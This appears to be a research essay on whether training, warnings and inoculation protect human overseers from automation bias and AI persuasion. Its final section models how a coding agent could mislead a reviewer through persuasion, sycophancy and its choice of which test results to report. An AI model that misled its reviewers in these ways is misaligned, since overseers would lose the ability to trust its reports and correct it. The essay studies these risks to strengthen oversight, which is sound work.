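| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The raw gap in reasoning scores is 11.6 points, and the statistically adjusted gap is 14.0. Both figures probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because they average over six cases, only three of which had errors, and because some participants never looked at the advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the raw gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points.

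On the other hand, the trial had no group without AI, so it shows that physicians do worse with flawed advice than with good advice, but not how much worse they do than with no advice. Their unaided score is unknown, but if it were, say, 78%, good advice would have raised scores by about 7 points and the flawed set would have lowered them by about 5. More than half the gap between the groups would then come from the benefit of good advice.

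It also can't show how much the training helped. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Measuring the benefit would take four groups, trained and untrained, with good and flawed advice:

benefit of training = points lost by untrained physicians − points lost by trained physicians

The trial gives only the second number, the 14 points that trained physicians lost. If untrained physicians would have lost 30 points, the course reduced the loss by more than half. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost 10, it increased the loss, perhaps by making physicians more comfortable with the tool. The trial does show that physicians can remain substantially susceptible after 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation. The bank shouldn't treat a certificate from such a course as evidence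 that the engineer will catch the agent's mistakes.

### A warning light

The follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), kept the same training but changed what physicians saw. It randomly divided 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups. All of them judged six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. The first group saw only the recommendations, while the second also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

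The traffic light was based on three AI models' ratings of the recommendation. According to the follow-up's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. The registration lists the raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them had apparently written the recommendations.

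The physicians with the light had more information than the others, in effect a second opinion on each case. The result therefore supports the use of second opinions, but provides little evidence about whether people can learn to resist a wrong answer unaided. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure, since the same group got both. Comparing the 7.6 points with the 14.0 from the first trial doesn't show that the warnings undid half the harm, because the first trial compared flawed advice with good advice, and in the second everyone got flawed advice.

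The light may also work less well outside an experiment. Other models can catch an error that a researcher has inserted into a sound recommendation, but they may share the mistakes a model makes on its own. If all three raters find the agent's explanation of the deleted check convincing, the engineer sees a green light on a dangerous change and may check it less than she would have without the light. The trial also made suspicion far more useful than it would be in a normal workload, because half the recommendations were wrong. A bank could copy the design, but it would need to test the light on the agent's real mistakes.

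### Does experience protect?

Years of practice in a job might protect people from accepting wrong AI answers better than a course does. In the best-known test, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers chose a category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

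| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested its staff only on correct suggestions would have seen little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. Sánchez cautions that the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's health depended on the readings. The radiologists had also just seen the system get ten out of ten right, so trusting it was partly reasonable.

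*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) had nine radiologists examine 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI product's markings and once without. The study examined the AI's own false alarms, which were spots it had wrongly marked as aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at these spots in 63% of ratings without the AI and 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figures were 60% and 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. Very experienced readers were certain in 63% of ratings both with and without the AI.

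This is the best result for experts in any of these studies, though it comes from only three people at each level. The task may also explain part of the result. An AI that marks a spot on a scan shows the radiologist where to look, and an expert can see within seconds that the supposed aneurysm is a harmless loop in the vessel. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that people benefit more from AI when they can check its output this easily than when checking takes much the same reasoning as solving the problem. The agent's claim that a check was a duplicate falls in between, because the engineer knows where in the code to look but has to understand how refunds work to know whether the claim is true.

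*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians' decisions with and without AI, which the studies of physicians in Pakistan and Dratsch's radiologists did not do. In the study, 259 American clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. After three cases without AI, one group saw all of the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The table shows decisions on the conditions for which the AI was nearly always wrong. I calculated d', the measure of sensitivity, from the two error rates.

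| Condition | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% | 0.10 |
| Wrong predictions hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% | 0.43 |

The clinicians did worse with wrong advice from the AI than they did alone. They almost lost the ability to tell which patients needed treatment, missing more needed treatments and also giving more unneeded ones. A change in their overall willingness to treat wouldn't explain both increases. Hiding the wrong predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones, perhaps because clinicians took the lack of a prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it. The researchers knew which predictions to hide only because they already knew the diagnoses.

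Training length also seemed to matter here. When clinicians were shown wrong predictions, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training. It fell by 9 points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before and by 12 among those who had not. Jabbour and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. The clinicians with AI experience were also older and more often physicians, so their small advantage may not come from using AI.

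The damage may be less frequent in ordinary conditions. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall. Wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of about 7%, within the range of 6% to 11% from earlier studies in other medical fields. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. These reversals were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, which is a concern for monitors because they work under time pressure all day.

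*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives another reason to think that some experiments exaggerate the problem. The four studies it covers that found no automation bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence for it. Many of the others paid online workers to make judgments in which they had no knowledge or stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. People paid by the task have little reason to check. The engineer knows her field and has a stake in the outcome, so the results from those workers may not apply to her. But the physicians, radiologists and clinicians above were also working on problems from their own professions, and wrong advice still affected most of them.

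Military cadets did relatively well in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail, received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the other group. Only about half of those trials had wrong advice. On that half alone, after adjustment for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

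West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this may have helped. It's hard to tell, because the academy also selects its students and the public had taken the test three years earlier. The cadets also changed their answers less often overall, so part of their advantage may be a general reluctance to switch. They switched more readily when they read that the adviser had been through "extensive testing". That is sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An AI agent that described its own work as thoroughly tested might exploit the same habit.

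The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but the researchers counted anyone who kept their first answer after correct advice as rejecting it. Judging by the trial numbers, this includes people whose first answer was already right, so the figure can't show whether teaching people to resist wrong advice also makes them reject good advice.

### Instruction, practice and accountability

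General instruction about AI has a poor record in the few relevant studies. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them diagnose a case before and after using a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate with the chatbot and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. So the students could tell, to some extent, that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement. As in Qazi's first trial, every participant received the instruction, so the study can't show its effect.

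Jabbour's clinicians received a more specific instruction. Before continuing, those who would see the "defers to you" message had to confirm that it expressed no opinion about the patient and that they should make their own assessment. They still missed more treatments than they had without AI. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), a pilot study of mammography, researchers tried to influence radiologists' attitudes to AI beforehand and found no significant difference in their errors. Radiologists with more experience of AI tools made about as many errors as those with less.

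Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from older research that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions can't prevent it. Training could still be worthwhile if it prevented only some of the errors, such as a third. Training that lets people experience the machine's failures does seem to reduce some of them.

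In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 people operated a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults for which the system raised no alarm, while others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms later monitored the process more carefully and made fewer errors of omission. But they checked the system's diagnoses no more than the others did, and were just as likely to follow a wrong one.

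The benefit was as narrow as in the Brazilian experiment on trainee doctors, where practice on one group of diseases gave no protection on another. People who see a system miss an alarm learn that there can be trouble without an alarm, but not that a confident diagnosis can be false. The bank would therefore need at least two kinds of practice case for the engineer, some in which the agent's report omits a dangerous change and some in which it explains one away. With 24 participants, the experiment is too small to rule out a modest effect on wrong diagnoses. Still, seeing failures happen had a different effect from only being warned about them, even though both groups knew that the system was fallible.

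Accountability is the other remedy with some support. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reported a benefit among people who saw themselves as accountable.

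The results were less clear with professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. More experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Perhaps professionals who answer for their work every day gain little from another reminder, as with the auditors who showed little recency effect even without extra accountability.

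It also matters which mistakes people have to answer for. Two of Kim's radiologists said the legal risk would make them feel compelled to order a follow-up for anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. The engineer would have a similar reason to defer if her manager asked for an explanation only when she overruled the agent. Sánchez endorses a rule that clinicians should record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, giving a reason other than that the system produced it. Under that rule, the engineer at the bank could not approve the change just because the agent says the check was a duplicate. She would have to name the other check that still protects refunds.

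## Do warnings and training help people resist persuasion by an AI?

In most experiments on automation bias, the AI supplied an answer and the experts decided what to do with it. A coding agent can also argue for its answer. If the engineer asks why the permission check is missing, the agent can give her six reasons within seconds, then respond to each of her objections. Even if she knows a lot about automation bias, she might still be convinced by the agent's arguments.

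### How persuasive are current models?

By 2025, several experiments had found that conversations with chatbots could change people's views on political issues and candidates. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with unusually persuasive people. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. AI moved them about 13 points further toward its side than a chat about an unrelated topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid preparation. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI's average.

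The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The share of false claims was also almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, so the engineer can't count on sensing when an agent misleads her.

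The effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about elections months away, but it doesn't help an overseer, whose approval takes effect the same day.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention auditors of AI systems as possible targets of persuasion, but their participants were members of the public. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points versus 7.0). Because this result compares the AI with human persuaders, it doesn't show how much knowledge protects people from the AI itself.

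The closest evidence on experts comes from a study of 244 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that when the consultants challenged a language model's analysis, the model defended it harder instead of reconsidering, with appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model gave them large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't requested. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of the study, concludes in an MIT Sloan article that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised".

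That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Downes notes on his website that the model was OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, and he doubts that the business task had a correct answer. Without one, nobody can tell which consultants were misled and which were right to give way. The study is still a good reason not to treat an agent's defence of its own work as a second check on it.

### A warning that worked and a label that didn't

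Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a one-paragraph warning. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans gave their views on a political topic before and after discussing it with a language model instructed to change those views. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

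The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and covered housing policy. The second used Grok 4.5, covered 15 issues, and included a group whose warning also said which side the model would argue for. This made no detectable difference, as the general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5. Perhaps the model's goal was obvious anyway, since it nearly always argued against what the person had just said. An engineer might gain more from knowing what her agent is trying to achieve, but the bank would have to find that out first.

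The warning clearly had an effect, but the 48% figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced attitude change by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point change among people who weren't warned. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and attitudes moved much more on some topics than on others. But part of the 8.4 points may be people drifting back from an extreme first answer, in which case the warning reduced actual persuasion by more than a quarter.

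Warnings did worse against an AI that took the user's side. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same banner with a note about the harm this can do. Both banners made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. But the banners barely changed how sure people were that they had been in the right, and did not make them more willing to apologise or make amends.

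| | Political persuasion | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Argued against the person's view | Agreed with the person |
| Form of the warning | A paragraph before the conversation | A banner during the conversation |
| When researchers measured opinions | Before and after | Only after |
| Effect on trust | No significant change in trust in AI generally | Less trust in this chatbot |
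| Effect on the AI's influence | 48% less attitude change | No significant effect (d of 0.09 or less) |

The most obvious explanation is the direction of the influence, meaning whether the model argues against a person's opinion or agrees with it. Someone who resists a model that argues against her keeps her opinion, which most people like to do and the warning gives her an excuse to do, whereas resisting a sycophantic model requires her to conclude that she was wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people even though they recognised it as insincere. They also cite a study in which warning labels failed to stop a sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. That study is particularly relevant because it changed the direction of the influence but kept the subject political.

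Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other reasons. The banners didn't reduce people's feeling that the chatbot understood and cared about them, and sycophancy may work through that feeling more than through people's judgment of how reliable the chatbot is. People may also believe that flattery works on others but not on them. Or the label may have given them a false sense of understanding the system, which can make people rely on it more.

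The two studies may also disagree less than their headlines do. If answers on the political scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, a reduction of 2.1 points would be a d of about 0.08. The sycophancy banners changed people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, in the helpful direction. The political experiments could detect such a small change more easily because they had each person's earlier opinion for comparison. Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues decided they would conclude that a label made no meaningful difference only if they could rule out a benefit of 0.15 or more. Only one of the four tests of the two explicit banners met that standard. Their study also had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot, so nobody can say what percentage of the sycophantic influence the banners removed. The results support the conclusion that the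 banners didn't help much, but they don't show that the banners had no effect.

Agreement is probably the bigger danger in a software review. An agent whose training rewarded approval has little reason to contradict the reviewer. If the engineer says a permission check looks redundant, a sycophantic agent will agree, and she will have no opposing argument to be suspicious of.

The banners also show why trust is a poor measure of protection. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found a similar gap between trust and persuasion. People reported more human-like trust in a model presented as American than in one presented as Chinese, but the supposed nationality made no difference to how far their attitudes moved. If the bank runs a course and then asks its engineers whether they trust the agent less, it will learn little about whether the agent still influences them.

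### Teaching people how models are trained

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces a longer intervention, LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model going through the stages of training. Players predict the next word, imitate example answers, and then choose between acceptable answers to earn a higher reward. Some of the material covers manipulation, including how models persuade with emotional appeals and personal details.

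The researchers randomly assigned 274 people to play the game or watch a video on the history of AI. Each person then dealt with one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to charity, one tried to get money without naming a cause, and one steered people toward certain hotels. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among people who had played the game. If half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been.

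The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the confidence interval for the reduction in odds runs from 4% to 65%. The money was also imaginary, though the researchers asked people to treat it as real. They did not test people again later, so we don't know whether the effect lasted even a week.

Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade, so self-rated literacy doesn't explain the benefit. Neither does trust in AI, which fell by similar amounts in both groups. The game may have worked as a long warning, since it showed people examples of manipulation shortly before they met a persuasive agent, and the history video presumably did not. If so, the bank could save time by showing its engineers a one-paragraph warning instead. The game may also have taught something useful that self-ratings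 can't detect. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because no group received only a warning.

### Inoculation

Inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s, holds that exposure to weak arguments can protect people against persuasion, much as a vaccine made from a weakened virus protects them against disease. Someone who meets a weak argument against her belief, and learns or works out how to refute it, should be better at resisting a strong one. A warning makes her realise that her belief could be attacked, but inoculation also requires her to practise answering the attack or see somebody else answer it.

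An inoculation for the engineer might begin with a bad argument for removing the permission check, such as that another function has a similar name. She would explain why the similar name proves nothing, and would then be better prepared when an agent makes the same argument with four file references and a diagram. Many recent programs teach people to recognise general techniques, such as fearmongering, instead of arguments about one subject. Researchers often call this prebunking when it targets misinformation.

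Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, used a chatbot to give people this practice. The chatbot argued for common misconceptions about subjects such as exercise and dental hygiene, and led people to refute them. Each person also read an essay supporting the truth on a second subject, wrote their own refutations on a third, and had no preparation on a fourth. They then read a persuasive but false essay and rated how certain they still were of the truth on a 15-point scale.

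Among the 61 people in the analysis, certainty fell by 2.2 points without preparation, 1.8 after reading, 1.6 after writing and 0.5 after the chatbot. The chatbot did significantly better than no preparation in a direct comparison. But a test of all four conditions together wasn't significant (p = 0.09), and no treatment had a significant benefit in a model that allowed for differences between people and subjects. From before the preparation to after the false essay, people lost less certainty with the reading (0.5 points) than with the chatbot (1.4). The experiment therefore gives only weak support for training overseers by having them practise against a chatbot, an attractive idea because a chatbot could produce a new bad argument every day.

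The false essay also came immediately after the preparation. Szabó and colleagues note that resistance is typically stronger after a delay, while van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, say that inoculation effects often wear off. Both could be true if people need time to develop their own counterarguments and later forget them. According to van der Linden and colleagues, memory is a leading predictor of how quickly the protection fades. Earlier research found that the effects of short lessons about one technique last longer than those of broad lessons that cover several. An agent can use more than one technique, so the bank faces a difficult choice between protection that lasts longer and protection that covers more techniques.

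Their own study found an effect that lasted for months. They showed British Instagram users a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, then asked them to identify the technique in a frightening made-up headline. About 60% of the people who had seen the video chose correctly, compared with 38% of a control group. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%.

Those figures need some caution. Only about 1% of users answered the question, the groups were not fully random, and the people who answered after five months were probably not the same people who answered earlier. The video group included only people who had watched at least half of the video. More importantly, the quiz had only one headline, which was manipulative, so someone who had learned to call every headline manipulative would have got it right.

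### Better judgment or more suspicion?

A warning could halve an agent's influence just by making the engineer stricter about all its arguments. Suppose the agent makes 95 sound arguments and 5 misleading ones, and she would normally accept 80% of each. If the warning halved both rates, she would accept two fewer misleading arguments but also reject 38 more sound ones.

The experiments with warnings can't rule out that warnings also make people dismiss accurate arguments. Orchinik and Rand always instructed the model to persuade, and they chose topics with reasonable arguments on both sides, so participants' views couldn't be scored as right or wrong. General trust in AI didn't drop significantly, which they take as a sign that the warning was targeted. But trust and influence can change separately, as the sycophancy banners showed, so stable trust is weak evidence that people would still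 have listened to an accurate argument. Orchinik and Rand call for research on how to make people more discerning and not just more sceptical.

LLMimic included honest persuasion, or something close to it, and the results are not encouraging. Players gave in less often to all three agents, including the one raising money for Save the Children. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may build a general resistance, but they also see signs of discernment, such as players rating the hotel agent as more truthful than the video group did. However, that agent was promoting hotels chosen in advance, and its most common persuasion technique was biased information. The higher rating seems to reflect a failure to notice this at least as much as good judgment.

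Research on news headlines has better data, because researchers can show people both true and false ones. However, two analyses reached opposite conclusions. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal to an earlier reanalysis of only eight studies.

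*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call any information false, but didn't improve their ability to tell true from false. Paying people for correct answers was the only intervention that improved this ability, and it didn't make them more likely to call information false overall.

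On inoculation, Simchon's analysis deserves more weight than the second one. The second analysis included only 729 inoculated people in its main comparison, according to its supplementary tables. Its researchers also had to convert ratings into true-or-false verdicts and discard answers at the midpoint of a scale, and they lost 28% of participants through missing data. Simchon's analysis has a weakness too, since one of its authors, Sander van der Linden, helped create one of the best-known inoculation games. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that some of the apparent increase in scepticism may be an artefact of study design, such as showing people more false items than true ones.

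The second analysis also reports that discrimination improved after three to four weeks. In the supplementary estimates, however, people with no training had also improved, by 0.18 in d' at four weeks, and the inoculated group had worsened by 0.22 relative to them. The delayed improvement therefore probably has little to do with inoculation, and the comparison is consistent with inoculation's effects fading.

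Learning to recognise a technique may not make people better at judging what is true. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but helped them tell true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, 50-second videos improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from ordinary ones. The 20-second versions helped people name the technique but mostly didn't improve that ability. This matters in a review because, while a frightening headline is at least somewhat suspect, a true report about safe code may be just as confident, detailed and quick to agree with the engineer as a misleading one.

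### Can people learn when an AI is wrong?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the overseer's problem by using questions with right answers. People first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others.

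When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. People could talk at length with an AI that was always wrong and not realize it. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, which is consistent with concerns about sycophancy.

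Unlike the sycophancy banners, feedback changed how far people followed the AI. But it seems to have taught them which assistant to trust rather than which arguments to accept. Across the experiments, there was little evidence that assistants were more convincing when they argued for the truth. In the first experiment, assistants that gave four correct answers and then argued for a false one moved people's confidence toward the false answer by about 46 points, almost the same as the average for all the reliable assistants' final arguments. That group had only 24 people, and the last question was one they had been unsure about, but an overseer is in a similar position. An agent that gets 95 out of 100 changes right earns her trust, and feedback on those 95 makes her more likely to accept the other five.

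True arguments had an advantage only when people were already very confident of their answer. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were better at resisting persuasion. Both findings suggest that knowledge of the subject might help, but confidence isn't the same as knowledge, and the participants were students answering puzzles.

### From political opinions to technical work

None of the experiments with warnings, LLMimic or inoculation tested specialists judging work in their own field. Nearly all the participants were members of the public, and most discussed politics, personal conflicts, health or the news. An engineer reviewing code differs from these participants in ways that could make her easier or harder to protect.

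The main advantage of an overseer reviewing an AI agent's code is that she can check the agent's claims. If the agent claims that another function still blocks unauthorised refunds, she can open the file or try to issue a refund without permission. No similar test can settle whether a neighbourhood needs denser housing. Training that prompts her to run such tests could therefore work better than training that only makes her doubtful, provided she has time to run them.

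On the other hand, a political warning helps people keep an opinion they already have, and the engineer may not have one. She first sees the 900-line change when the agent presents it. If she stops believing the agent's account, she has no account of her own until she reads the code. She may also gain little from being told that AI can mislead her. Someone discussing family values with a chatbot might not know that, but the engineer's employer has her monitor the agent because it already knows the risk.

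Participants in these experiments saw a warning once and had one conversation, or at most a few, but an overseer may work with the same agent every day. Most of what it tells her will be true, and *AI Watchdog* notes that nobody has established whether prebunking works in conversations where helpful and manipulative messages alternate. It also cites brain-imaging research in which people often disregarded warnings that interrupted another task, but did so much less when the same warnings appeared at a quieter moment. An overseer might also soon stop noticing a banner that stays above the agent's chat window all year.

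A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could train a random half of a group of experienced engineers, then have all of them discuss code changes with an agent that always argues for approval, though only half of the changes are safe. They would compare how often the trained and untrained engineers rejected the unsafe changes and the safe ones, and repeat the test some months later. The agent would need to argue equally well for both kinds of change, or the engineers could learn to spot weak arguments without getting better at spotting unsafe code.

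## What can a model do when it chooses the evidence a reviewer sees?

If the bank's training worked perfectly, the engineer would no longer anchor, react to wording or give way to a persuasive argument, but she would still judge each change partly from evidence the agent picked. The agent decides which tests to run and which results to mention, and those choices can lead even an unbiased reviewer to the wrong verdict.

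### Three passes out of ten

Imagine a flawed change that passes each of ten tests with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The agent's report has room for three results, so the agent can show nothing but passes unless the change passed fewer than three tests. Ten tests have 1,024 equally likely patterns of results. One pattern has no passes, 10 have one pass and 45 have two. The chance that the agent has three passes to show is therefore

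1 − (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 = 94.5%

If the engineer had picked three of the tests at random, all three would have passed only 12.5% of the time.

Three passes should reassure her much less if the agent picked the tests than if she picked them at random. Suppose sound changes pass each test 90% of the time, and she starts out thinking this change is as likely to be sound as flawed. If she picked the tests at random, three passes have a probability of 72.9% for a sound change and 12.5% for a flawed one, so she should become 85% confident that the change is sound. If the agent picked them, the probabilities are nearly 100% and 94.5%, so she should be only 51% confident.

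If an engineer assumes that the agent's three results are a random sample, she will arrive at 85% without making a mistake in her reasoning. Every sentence in the report is true, and considering the opposite won't help much unless it leads her to ask how many tests the agent ran. Once she knows it ran ten, she can treat each missing result as a failure, which gives an agent with a sound change a reason to show all ten.

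Omissions are hard to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The reviewers weren't human, and Litvak didn't count false alarms. But people probably also find omissions harder to notice than mistakes on the page, because they have to know what should have been there.

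### Persuading a reviewer who makes no mistakes

In that example, the engineer is safe once she knows how the agent chose its evidence. But *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a sender can sometimes benefit from choosing the evidence even when the receiver knows exactly how the sender chose it. The paper's example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts, but the same arithmetic applies to code.

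Of every 100 changes, 30 are sound. The engineer approves a change if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be sound. With no report she rejects everything, because 30% is below her threshold. With a fully informative report she approves the 30 sound changes.

Now suppose the sender commits to a different rule to get as many approvals as possible. It will recommend all 30 sound changes and a random 30 of the 70 unsound ones, and label the other 40 unsound. Half of the 60 recommended changes are sound, so the engineer knows that any one of them is exactly 50% likely to be sound, and she approves it. The sender gets 60% of the changes approved, although both sides know that only 30% are sound.

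The sender can't do better than that. At least half of the recommended changes must be sound or she will stop approving them, and there are only 30 sound changes to go round. In general, as long as the share of sound work is below the threshold,

highest approval rate = share of sound work / approval threshold

which here is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. She ends up with 70 correct verdicts out of 100 (30 sound changes approved and 40 unsound ones rejected). She would also have had 70 if she had ignored the sender and rejected everything. By her own standard, the report has done her no good at all.

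The formula suggests a remedy, which is to raise the threshold.

| Approval threshold | Changes approved (of 100) | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 75% | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 90% | 33.3 | 30 | 3.3 |

In this model, a stricter reviewer doesn't end up rejecting more good work, as would usually happen, because a sender who knows the threshold has to send a more informative report to get anything approved. The bank would have to announce the higher threshold and keep to it, because if the sender went on using the old rule, the engineer would reject all 60 recommended changes, including the sound ones.

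The result depends on strong assumptions. The sender must commit to the rule before learning which changes are sound, and then report its result honestly. Without that commitment, the sender would gain by recommending the other 40 unsound changes as well. The engineer would expect this, so the recommendations would give her no information and she would go back to rejecting everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with less power to commit can never gain more than one with full commitment, so 60% is an upper limit. The engineer must also know the rule, agree with the sender about the 30%, and have no other information about the change.

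An AI agent may nearly satisfy the first assumption. Its developers fix its weights before the bank uses it, so its reporting habits may be fairly stable. But the engineer probably doesn't know those habits, and the 60% limit holds only if she understands the agent's rule. If she wrongly believes that the agent recommends only sound work, it could recommend all 100 changes and she would approve every one.

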